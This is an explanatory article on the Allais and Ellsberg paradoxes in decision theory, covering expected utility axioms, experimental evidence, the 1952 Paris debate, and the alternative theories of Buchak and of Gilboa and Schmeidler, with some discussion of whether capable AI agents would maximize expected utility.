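# The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes in rationalist and AI risk thought: human error or evidence against maximization?

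## The gambles in which people depart from expected utility

The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes are patterns of choice between gambles that conflict with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the first in 1952 and published it in 1953. The American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg presented the second in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Each paradox involves two questions about which of two bets a person prefers. Many people, including some who know the theory well, give a pair of answers that nobody who maximizes expected utility could give.

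Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether such answers are mistakes. The rationalist community, the readers and writers around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, later took up the argument. Many of them are concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and some expect a very capable AI to behave as an expected utility maximizer. That expectation is easier to hold if people who violate the theory are mistaken.

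### Utility and the axioms

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximizer takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared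 with 4. The best choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes.

Utility is also different from money. In 1738 Bernoulli pointed out that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. A person whose utility curve flattens in this way is risk-averse, meaning she prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout. Expected utility theory can represent an aversion to risk in money only through such a curve, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), explains, and Allais's example depends on that restriction.

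The best-known justification for averaging utilities comes from the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the expected utility rule from conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning lists of prizes with stated probabilities. The modern version has three conditions. The first, ordering, means that she can compare any two lotteries, and that if she likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z. The second, continuity, means that if Y falls between X and Z in her ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.

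The remaining condition, independence, is the one that Allais attacked. Take any lotteries X, Y and Z, and any probability p above zero. She prefers X to Y if and only if she prefers

X with probability p, and Z otherwise

to

Y with probability p, and Z otherwise.

The Z part is the same on both sides, so it should make no difference. The 1947 book did not state this condition. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, notes that it emerged in later work, and takes his own version from a 1952 paper by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage.

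The representation theorem proves that a person's preferences satisfy these three conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are the two things that differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Because the theorem only shows that two descriptions of her preferences are equivalent, it is no evidence that she has utilities in her head or computes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an observer who can represent an agent as a maximizer with orderly beliefs can also represent her as a non-maximizer with disorderly ones. The theorem also does not establish that reason requires the conditions, which needs a separate argument. It does guarantee that anyone whose choices fit no utility function has broken at least one of them.

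Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage, an American statistician, removed that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He laid down postulates under which a person's choices among bets reveal both her utilities and her probabilities. Under the most important of these, the sure-thing principle, a result that two acts share in some states of the world should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg gave one rationale. Suppose a person would not prefer the second of two acts to the first if she knew that a certain event would not happen. If the event does happen, the two acts pay the same, so she would not prefer the second then either. So she should not prefer it before she knows whether the event will happen.

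Independence and the sure-thing principle express much the same idea, but they are mathematically distinct, since independence concerns mixtures of lotteries with known probabilities and the sure-thing principle concerns states of the world. Economists in the early 1950s often failed to distinguish them. According to Mongin, Allais also made this mistake, using his example against Savage's sure-thing principle when he should have used it against independence.

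### Allais's two pairs

Allais asked for two choices, one between A and B and one between C and D. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| Gamble | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

The answers he had in mind were A and D. Both choices are easy to sympathize with. B has a higher average payout than A (139 million against 100 million), but it carries a 1% chance of getting nothing instead of a fortune. In the second pair, the most likely result of either gamble is nothing, so it seems worth giving up one percentage point of probability to multiply the prize by five.

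Now suppose that someone with utility function u chooses this way. Her preference for A over B means that

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0).

Her preference for D over C means that

0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100).

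The two results contradict each other, whatever numbers stand for u(0), u(100) and u(500).

No degree of risk aversion in the utility curve can explain choosing both A and D. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of 500 million at 1, and let v be the utility of 100 million. Choosing A requires v to be greater than 10/11, or about 0.91, while choosing D requires v to be less than 10/11. A very cautious person with v at 0.95 would take the certain 100 million, but she would also have to take C, since 0.11 × 0.95 is 0.1045 and D is worth only 0.10. A bolder person with v at 0.5 would have to take B and D. As risk aversion rises, v passes 10/11 and both choices switch together, from B and D to A and C.

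Mongin rewrites the gambles to locate the fault in a particular axiom. He uses an auxiliary lottery, L, that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. A and B both give 100 million in 89% of cases, and in the other 11% A gives 100 million and B gives L. C and D differ from each other in the same way, but both give nothing in the 89%. Independence implies that the 89% should not matter, so both choices depend only on whether one prefers 100 million or L. A person who chooses A and D prefers 100 million in the first choice and L in the second. This rewriting assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities, and someone who wants to keep independence could blame that assumption instead.

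The contradiction depends on the assumption that a sum of money has the same utility however it arrives, which several theorists, including Loomes and Sugden, have denied. A person who chooses B and gets nothing has given up a certain 100 million, and her disappointment may make that outcome worse than getting nothing from D. If the two outcomes have different utilities, the contradiction disappears. But the philosopher John Broome pointed out that if outcomes could be redescribed without limit, any preferences would be consistent with the axioms. He proposed counting two outcomes as different only where the difference justifies preferring one to the other.

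### The common-ratio gambles

Allais published a second example, which involves no shared 89%. A person may prefer 100 million francs for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, and yet prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. The second pair is the first with both probabilities of winning divided by 100, hence the name common-ratio effect. (The usual name for the pattern in the first example is the common-consequence effect.)

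The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used rounder numbers. Many of their subjects chose $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. If the utility of winning nothing is set to 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000). The second implies that 0.20·u(4,000) > 0.25·u(3,000), or, dividing by 0.25, that 0.8·u(4,000) > u(3,000). The two inequalities contradict each other, so again no utility function fits both choices.

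### How often people choose this way

Allais circulated his questions among colleagues and correspondents in 1952. Mongin, relying on a note Allais published in 1979, puts the rate of violations at 46%. The economist Bertrand Munier, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, put it at about 65% and added that Savage himself had chosen A and D. In the controlled experiments of the late 1960s and 1970s, by Mongin's count, between 27% and 61% of subjects violated expected utility theory. The highest figure comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who carefully chose prizes of 2,400 and 2,500.

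Most violators also choose the same pair of gambles. When the economist John Conlisk put Allais's original question to 236 people, 44% chose A and D, and only 7% chose the opposite violation, B and C. Careless answering alone would have split the violators more evenly between the two pairs.

In later experiments, the results varied with the design. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, report the Allais pattern in 38 of 81 experimental designs, no systematic pattern in 27, and the reverse pattern in 16. The common-ratio effect, Allais's other example, appeared in a larger share of designs, 85 of 143, with no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15.

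The size of the prizes is one reason for the spread. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, includes data from a large study by Huck and Müller with a representative sample of the Dutch population. About 49% of respondents violated the theory when the prizes were imaginary millions, and about 26% when they were real and no larger than $28. Among students in a laboratory playing for the same small real sums, the figure was 8%. Presentation also matters. When Conlisk laid out the gambles in three steps instead of as a single list of probabilities, the share choosing A and D fell from 44% to 11%, below the 17% who made the opposite violation. Changing Allais's lopsided numbers can also reverse the effect. Compared with A, his gamble B moves 11 points of probability away from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to winning nothing.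 Experiments that divide the points equally tend to find more people choosing B and C than A and D.

The common-ratio effect may not reflect a preference at all. People sometimes choose differently when they face the same question twice. If their errors are random and about equally large in every question, they will err more often in the scaled-down pair, where the two options are closer in expected utility. Someone who prefers the safer option in both pairs would then choose it reliably in the first pair but less reliably in the second, which looks like the common-ratio effect. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people to value the gambles, and found no systematic common-ratio preference.

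Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation method is biased under ordinary assumptions about noise. They propose a stricter test on choices, which counts an effect only when the majority prefers the safer option in one pair and the riskier option in the other. Random error of the usual kind can shrink a majority towards an even split but cannot reverse it. By this test, 41% of the 143 common-ratio designs show the effect and 7% show the reverse. On McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, which cover a wider range of probabilities and prizes, the test finds the effect in 10% of cases and the reverse in 10%. So noise does not explain away the classic results, but they come from a fairly narrow set of gambles and do not show how people handle risk in general.

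### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg asked what happens when people aren't given all the probabilities, as they are in Allais's questions. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the subject chooses first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
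|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported that people very frequently prefer I to II and IV to III. In each pair they prefer the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 30 balls in 90 for I and 60 in 90 for IV. The chance of winning could be anything from zero to two-thirds with II, and from one-third to certainty with III.

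R, B and Y are the probabilities the person assigns to red, black and yellow. There are only two prizes, so a maximizer takes the bet she thinks is more likely to win. Preferring I to II means R > B. Preferring IV to III means B + Y > R + Y, and therefore B > R, which contradicts the first preference. The ball counts show the same contradiction. The first choice makes sense for someone who expects fewer than 30 black balls, and the second for someone who expects fewer than 30 yellow ones, but there are 60 black and yellow balls in total.

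The choices violate the sure-thing principle. I and II both pay nothing on yellow, while III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. The two pairs are otherwise identical, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

The shape of the utility curve is irrelevant in Ellsberg's case because there are only two prizes, $100 and nothing. No probabilities fit the choices, whatever utilities a person assigns, as long as $100 is better than nothing. In Allais's case, the probabilities are fixed and no utilities fit. Ellsberg attributed the difference to what he called ambiguity, a property of the person's information that is high when evidence is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. Dislike of ambiguous bets is now called ambiguity aversion, as distinct from risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambles even when their odds are known.

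Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He had put such questions to many people, including leading economists and statisticians, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", as he wrote of a companion example with two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the probabilities of red and black must add up to one for each urn.

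### Three uses of the theory

What these choices count against depends on what the theory is for, and writers have put it to three uses.

Economists have used expected utility to describe and predict what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* dates the first doubts about how well it does this to the mid-twentieth century. When the theory is used this way, a violation is a failed prediction, and how often and where violations occur are empirical questions. A theory can fail in places and still be the best available. Blavatskyy and colleagues remark that a theory consistent with nine in ten of the subjects in a small-stakes laboratory test is doing remarkably well. The alternatives also fail in places. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested both of Allais's effects over a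 wide range of gambles and found no prominent theory that could explain all the results.

Savage and many philosophers have used expected utility theory as a standard for how people ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls normative decision theory a minimal account of rationality, because it concerns how a person's preferences fit together and not whether her desires are good. Widespread violations are weak evidence against a standard, just as common mistakes in long division are no reason to revise arithmetic. Violations would matter more if people understood the conflict with the theory and still stood by their choices, or if those choices left them no worse off. Ellsberg said that many of his subjects "neither wish nor tend to conform". Because he said they did not wish to conform, his claim challenges the theory as a standard as well as a description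 of how people choose.

The third use is as a model of any intelligent agent, human or not. LessWrong's *Expected utility formalism* defines the framework as a probability distribution over the consequences of actions combined with a utility function over those consequences. This definition isn't specific to people, and writers on AI risk have applied the framework to machines that nobody has yet built. Used this way, the theory predicts that a sufficiently capable agent will choose as though it were maximizing some utility function. The representation theorem alone can't support this prediction, because it doesn't explain why a capable agent would satisfy the axioms. One common answer is that agents that violate the axioms are vulnerable to money pumps, which are sequences of trades that are certain to leave them worse off.

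Human choices bear on this forecast only indirectly. People are intelligent agents, so if able and reflective people persist in the Allais and Ellsberg patterns, it is false that every intelligent agent maximizes expected utility. A defender can still make the narrower claim that agents much more capable than people will do so. The relevant evidence is then whether violations become rarer as ability rises. Whether the forecast is true is also a separate question from whether the axioms are the right standard of rationality. An AI might satisfy the axioms because its developers trained it to be consistent, and that would not make it irrational for a person to pay for certainty. The axioms might also be the right standard even if very capable agents continue to violate them.

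People who choose A and D, or I and IV, may be making an error that a better reasoner would avoid, or their choices may be evidence against expected utility maximization, as a standard of rationality or as a model of intelligence. Which interpretation is better supported depends on whether the choices leave people worse off, whether people reject their choices on reflection, and whether the violations become less common as people or AI systems become more capable.

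## Allais and Ellsberg: people who choose this way are rational

Allais devised his gambles to argue about how a rational person should choose, and he thought the people who took A and D were reasoning well. His view is easy to miss because later economists and psychologists mostly used the gambles as evidence of how people do choose. Ellsberg defended the choices in his urn example more cautiously. Later theorists worked out exact rules under which each pattern of choices makes sense.

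### The Paris conference of May 1952

From 12 to 17 May 1952, France's national research agency, the CNRS, hosted a conference in Paris on the theory of risk in economics. Mongin, who has studied the proceedings in detail, describes two camps. Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson led the defenders of expected utility. Nearly all the American participants sided with them, so Allais called his opponents the American school, although the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti also supported them. The other camp consisted of three Frenchmen: Allais and the engineers Massé and Morlat.

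Both camps largely agreed that expected utility fails to describe how real people choose. The economist Jacob Marschak said early in the conference that it was "too rigid" for that purpose and that he would defend it only as a norm. Savage presented his axioms as principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene", and claimed only that people sometimes act on them. Samuelson called the theory "rather insignificant" for explaining actual behaviour. Only Milton Friedman made a sustained attempt to turn the discussion towards empirical generalizations, and he got a terse response. The focus on norms suited Allais, who told the conference that the question was whether a rational man should follow expected utility, and that the problem "lies here and nowhere else".

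Suppose a person prefers lottery X to lottery Y and must choose between two mixtures, one of X and Z and the other of Y and Z, with the same chance of Z in each. Samuelson argued that a rational person should choose the mixture containing X, because her choice makes no difference if she gets Z, and otherwise she would rather have X. Ellsberg later gave a similar rationale for the sure-thing principle.

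Allais replied that Samuelson was reasoning as though part of the uncertainty had already gone. Before the draw, the person is choosing a whole combination of chances, and Z may go better with Y than with X. Allais called this complementarity. (Theorists later developed the exchange into a debate about choices made in stages, and about whether people who violate independence come to harm in them.)

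Morlat gave the conference a more vivid example. In each of two choices, a person can turn a 50% chance of winning 2,000 francs into a 50% chance of winning a million. In exchange, her risk of going to the guillotine rises by one percentage point, and her chance of winning 1,000 francs falls by one point. The risk of death rises from 1% to 2% in the first choice and from 49% to 50% in the second. Morlat said that many people thought to be reasonable refuse the first trade and accept the second, and that he did not find this unreasonable. An expected utility maximizer must treat the two trades alike, because the change in probabilities is the same in both.

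Allais's own gambles appear nowhere in the recorded discussions. Heukelom (2013) writes in *Maurice Allais, Jimmie Savage and the Allais paradox* that Allais first put the problem to Savage over lunch during the conference. Savage gave answers that violated his own theory, and later withdrew them. Allais also questioned de Finetti and several other participants, according to Munier, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022). Mongin follows the historians Jallais and Pradier, who doubt that the problem circulated before the conversation with Savage. He suggests that Allais turned to concrete examples because his more abstract arguments at the conference had persuaded nobody.

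Historians disagree about what kind of argument this was. In *A history of the Allais paradox* (2014), Heukelom holds that Allais treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, while Savage saw the axioms as more general characterizations, so the two never found common ground. Several others, including Guala, say that the theory's defenders first claimed it described behaviour, then retreated to calling it a norm once counterexamples appeared. Mongin rejects both accounts, but he credits Guala with seeing that Allais's objection was normative. In *Le paradoxe d'Allais* (2014), Mongin also acknowledges that his own earlier work on the subject was criticized by Guala on good historical grounds.

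The proceedings are strong evidence against the story of a retreat, since Marschak and Samuelson had given up the descriptive claim before anyone had heard of Allais's gambles. Savage is a harder case, because he and Friedman had defended the theory as a description in 1948, but by 1952 he was already stressing its appeal as a norm. Heukelom's reading is also closer to Mongin's than it seems. Allais thought observation could count against the axioms, but he wanted observations of people he had reason to consider rational.

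### Allais's argument

Allais wrote a long memoir in the summer of 1952 and drew from it the article that made his gambles famous, *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953). Mongin finds a four-step argument in it. Allais first sets aside how people actually behave, since everyone agreed that expected utility theory fails to describe it. He then denies that a set of axioms can settle whether expected utility is rational, because a theorem that derives the rule from axioms leaves open whether the axioms are rational.

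The third step is a definition of rationality that is weaker than his opponents'. A rational person, Allais says, pursues consistent ends and uses means suited to them. He draws three requirements from this:

- Ordering: she can rank her options consistently.
- Objective probabilities: she uses them wherever they are available. Allais understood them as frequencies.
- Dominance: if one gamble gives her at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of prize, and a better chance of reaching some level, she prefers it.

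These requirements do not entail expected utility, because a person can meet all of them and still choose A and D. She can use the stated probabilities correctly. Dominance does not decide either choice, because A and C give her a better chance of winning at least 100 million francs than B and D do (100% against 99%, and 11% against 10%), but only B and D give her any chance of 500 million. Her two preferences do not form a cycle, and some rules that rank every gamble consistently, such as Buchak's below, allow both. She does violate independence, which is a stronger condition than dominance.

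Allais left independence out because he objected to judging gambles only by their average utility. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), he argues that such a rule neglects how the "psychological values" of the outcomes are spread around their average, which he considered the fundamental psychological element of risk. If two gambles offer the same average satisfaction but one carries a chance of great disappointment, he thought a prudent person could reasonably prefer the other.

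Allais's objection assumes that utility measures how strongly a person wants each prize, apart from any gamble. Most of his opponents instead defined utilities as the numbers that make the expected utility formula fit a person's choices among gambles, so those numbers already reflected her attitude to risk. This answers the complaint about spread, but no utilities fit the choice of both A and D.

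Allais gave two reasons for choosing A and D. The first is "the preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty". A guarantees a large sum, and a very prudent person will not give up that guarantee for a gamble. The other pair offers no guarantee, so she can try for the larger prize. The second reason is complementarity, the idea he had used against Samuelson. An 11% chance of winning 100 million makes the win certain if the other 89% also brings 100 million, but the win remains unlikely if the other 89% brings nothing. Complementarity is the more general reason because it can also apply when no option is certain, as in Morlat's example.

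An opponent could object that Allais had chosen a definition that suited him, just as the Americans had chosen their axioms. Mongin conjectures that Allais added his fourth step to meet this objection. This step, which Allais called the "experimental definition of rationality", is to find people whom everyone agrees to be rational and observe how they choose. If they choose A and D, then either those choices are compatible with rationality or everyone is wrong to consider these people rational.

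Mongin distinguishes two conclusions that Allais might have drawn. The weak conclusion is that a rational person may depart from expected utility theory. The strong one is that in some circumstances she must, because following the theory would be irrational for someone as prudent as she is. Allais was tempted by the strong conclusion, but his two reasons support only the weak one. They explain why someone might sensibly choose A and D, but they don't imply that choosing B and D, or A and C, would be a mistake. Mongin thinks the strong conclusion also requires that the person live by general rules she is prepared to answer for, and that those rules be compatible only with the choices that violate the theory.

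The philosopher Patrick Suppes reviewed a longer version of Allais's *Econometrica* article. In *Review of Maurice Allais, Critique des Postulats et Axiomes de l'École Américaine* (1959), he agreed that axioms do not define rationality, and compared them with rules of inference in logic. Logicians define validity independently of the rules, as truth of the conclusion in every possible world where the premises are true, and then check the rules against that definition. Suppes knew of no serious attempt to define rationality in a comparable way, and he thought Allais's talk of consistent ends and suitable means was far too vague to serve as a definition.

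Suppes also objected that Allais's examples owe their appeal to special psychological facts about particular people, which are not directly relevant to a general theory of rationality. He wanted a theory more demanding than Savage's, while Allais's was less demanding. But expected utility theory already allows for some psychological differences between people. It doesn't specify how fast a person's utility for money should flatten, so a cautious investor and a bold one can both be rational. Allais wanted the same freedom for attitudes to the spread of outcomes. Suppes's objection works only if there is some reason to treat those attitudes differently, which would have to come from an argument like Samuelson's.

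### The 1952 questionnaire

Later in 1952, Allais tried to apply the experimental definition. He sent a long questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to members of his Paris seminar. In his Nobel lecture, he describes about a hundred subjects with enough training in probability "that they could be considered to behave rationally". He published the questions in *La psychologie de l'homme rationnel devant le risque* (1953), but did not analyse the answers thoroughly until the 1970s.

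The note that reports 46% violations in his main example is only about a dozen lines long. Other counterexamples in the questionnaire produced higher violation rates, which he did not discuss. Most of the questions were instead meant to measure the strength of people's preferences numerically. One question asked whether the subject's preference for inheriting 10 million over nothing was stronger than her preference for inheriting 150 million over 10 million.

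The survey was a poor experiment. Allais did not select the respondents rigorously, and the two groups did not answer exactly the same questions. Mongin gives a total of 101 sets of answers, but his counts for the two groups, 53 from the correspondents and 49 from the seminar, add up to 102. In 1954 the psychologist Ward Edwards dismissed the questionnaire as unusable.

The survey was even weaker as a test of what rational people do. Allais decided in advance who counted as rational, based largely on their training, but someone can understand probability without having thought about what she wants from a gamble. In the main example, 46% of the people he selected violated the theory, so just over half gave answers that fit it. Even if his selection was sound, the survey supports at most the weak conclusion that rational people may choose either way.

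In his Nobel lecture Allais made a much stronger claim, that no utility index could explain the observed behaviour of any of the subjects. This is consistent with the 46%, because a person can satisfy the theory in one example and violate it elsewhere in a long questionnaire. But even a committed expected utility maximizer would probably make a few mistakes over many numerical questions, and those would be enough to prevent an exact fit.

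### Ellsberg's persistent violators

Ellsberg also questioned well-informed people, but after they answered, he invited them to reconsider their choices in light of Savage's axioms. Someone who then called her choices a mistake would confirm that the axioms were her standard, even if she did not always follow them. Ellsberg reports that few people reacted this way.

Ellsberg reported that Samuelson and the economist Gerard Debreu obeyed the axioms, or said they would. Marschak, who had defended expected utility as a norm in Paris, violated them "cheerfully, even with gusto". The decision theorist Howard Raiffa tended to violate them by intuition, felt guilty about it and went back to analyse the problem further. Others kept violating them with regret, including people who had felt committed to the axioms and were dismayed to find that they wanted to break them. Savage himself was still violating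 them when Ellsberg last tested him, and Ellsberg wrote that he had been reluctant to test him again.

These reports are stronger evidence than a tally of first answers would be, because the people in them understood the axioms as well as anyone. But they are still anecdotes, since Ellsberg gave no figures, used imaginary bets, and questioned people himself. Later experimenters presented subjects with the arguments on each side in a more controlled way, with mixed results.

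Ellsberg wrote that he was more interested in predicting reflective choices than in whether the axioms are acceptable as norms, and that he was not trying to judge in his article whether people who violate them are foolish. Discussions with the economist Thomas Schelling had given him doubts about their reasons. But he counted himself among them, saw no obvious basis for saying that they would do worse in the long run, and thought it out of the question to dismiss their behaviour as irrational.

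### What ambiguity adds to risk

Ellsberg treated ambiguity as a third feature of a bet, besides how good the prizes are and how likely the person thinks each one is. A person may use all her evidence to judge black and yellow equally likely in the 90-ball urn, and still wonder how far she can trust that judgment. She can't adjust the probabilities to reflect her answer, because they already take into account the evidence for and against each colour. Ellsberg expected the same question to arise outside the laboratory, such as when people judge how a new president will perform or how a research project will turn out.

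He noted that this concern does more than break ties. Many people betting on red still prefer the urn with the known mixture when it holds 49 red balls and 51 black. They accept a slightly lower estimated probability of winning in exchange for better information. If the known odds get bad enough, they switch to the other urn.

Plain pessimism about prizes does not explain the choices. The worst result of all four bets on the 90-ball urn is $0, and the best is $100, so someone who looked only at the extremes would be indifferent in both pairs. Ellsberg suggested that people look instead at the worst expectation, meaning the lowest average payoff under any probabilities that still seem reasonable. They weigh it against the expectation under their best estimate:

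value = ρ × (expectation on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst reasonable expectation)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures the person's confidence in her best estimate. Ellsberg gave $100 a utility of 6 and $0 a utility of 0, and set ρ at 1/4. Her best estimate is that each colour has a probability of 1/3, but any split of the 60 black and yellow balls is reasonable.

| Bet | Best estimate | Worst expectation | Value with ρ = 1/4 |
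|---|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| II (black) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| III (red or yellow) | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| IV (black or yellow) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

This person prefers I to II and IV to III. If she sees a few balls drawn and her confidence rises to 3/4, the values of I, II, III and IV become 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 4. Her choices stay the same, but the gap within each pair narrows. At full confidence she is indifferent in both pairs and no longer conflicts with Savage's axioms.

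Ellsberg imagined a defender of the axioms accusing this person of counting the bad possibilities twice. The defender says her best estimate already includes them, weighted by how likely she thinks they are, so she should use it. She replies that she knows her best estimate rests on little evidence. She would act on it if the stakes were pennies, but when they are high she wants an action whose prospects do not depend much on which estimate is right, as long as its expected value by her best estimate is only slightly below that of the best alternative.

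The accusation is fair if the person's estimates express everything about her uncertainty that should affect her choice, but whether they do is the point in dispute. Her reply also has a drawback, which Ellsberg acknowledged. The rule favours familiar courses of action over new ones, because people usually have better information about what they already do, and it may do so even when the familiar course is very risky.

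### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Allais's prudent person cares about how a gamble's outcomes are spread, but not every way of caring about spread is sensible. Suppose she values a gamble at its average utility minus twice the variance, a standard measure of spread. A free lottery ticket with a 10% chance of a prize with utility 1, and otherwise nothing, is then worth 0.1 − 2 × 0.09 = −0.08 to her, so she would turn it down. Turning it down violates dominance and so fails even Allais's weak definition of rationality.

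The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), avoids this problem. It describes a person by her utilities, her probabilities and a third element, a function r that represents her attitude to risk. She starts from the utility of the worst outcome, which the gamble guarantees. For each better outcome, she adds the improvement in utility, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes, from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

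REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P(x₃)) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

The function r rises from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a chance of improvement counts for less than its probability, and the value of a gamble equals the average utility of the worse of two independent plays of it. Because r always rises, increasing the chance of a better prize always makes a gamble more valuable, so the rule respects dominance.

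Take r(p) = p² and let the utilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million be 0, 1 and 2. Allais's four gambles then have these values:

A = 1

B = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.0100 = 0.9901

C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

D = 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.0200

She chooses A and D. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose B and D, since B has an expected utility of 1.09. In both pairs, the riskier gamble lowers her chance of winning anything by one percentage point and gives her a 10% chance of the top prize. The chance of the top prize adds 0.01 to the gamble's value in both pairs. The lost percentage point subtracts 0.0199 when her chance of winning falls from 100% to 99%, but only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%. The shape of r therefore produces Allais's preference for security near certainty.

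The function r(p) = p² does not produce Allais's common-ratio effect. It gives an 80% chance of $4,000 0.64 times the value of $4,000 for certain. Dividing both probabilities by four, to 20% and 25%, leaves the ratio of the two weights at 0.64, so the person's preference stays the same. The effect appears with r(p) = (p + p²)/2 and utility equal to money. The sure $3,000 is then worth more than the 80% chance of $4,000 (3,000 against 2,880), but the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth more than the 25% chance of $3,000 (480 against about 469). The theory can therefore accommodate both examples, but it does not predict either until someone specifies r.

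Economists had used formulas of this kind since the 1980s to describe behaviour, but Buchak defends hers as a standard of rationality. A rational person must take effective means to her ends, but in Buchak's view people can rationally differ in how they trade a secure minimum against a chance of something better, just as they differ in what they want.

Apart from problems with choices made in stages, the most serious objection is essentially Samuelson's. Only one outcome will occur, so if the draw gives the person 100 million francs, it is hard to see why the value of that money should depend on what she would have won in a different draw. Buchak can accept that the money's value stays the same and say that the other possible outcomes change how much the chance of winning it contributes to the gamble as a whole. A guaranteed minimum is a property of the whole gamble rather than of any single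 outcome, so valuing outcomes one at a time misses it.

The objector can answer that if the person cares about security, her feelings about it belong in the description of the outcomes. Winning nothing, for example, would include the regret of having passed up a fortune. But someone may care about a secure minimum when she chooses, even if she expects no regret afterwards. Buchak's reply shows that this concern is intelligible and can follow a consistent rule, but it doesn't settle whether the concern is a good reason for choosing. Samuelson and Allais had already disagreed about that in 1952.

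### The worst-case expectation rule

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave worst-case reasoning an axiomatic foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of the single one Savage used. The person calculates each act's expected utility under every distribution in the set, then chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

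For the 90-ball urn, let q be the probability of drawing a black ball, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and let winning have utility 1.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II (black) | q | 0, if there are no black balls |
| III (red or yellow) | 1 − q | 1/3, if there are no yellow balls |
| IV (black or yellow) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

She chooses I and IV. No single value of q explains both choices, because the worst case for II is an urn with no black balls and the worst case for III is an urn with no yellow balls.

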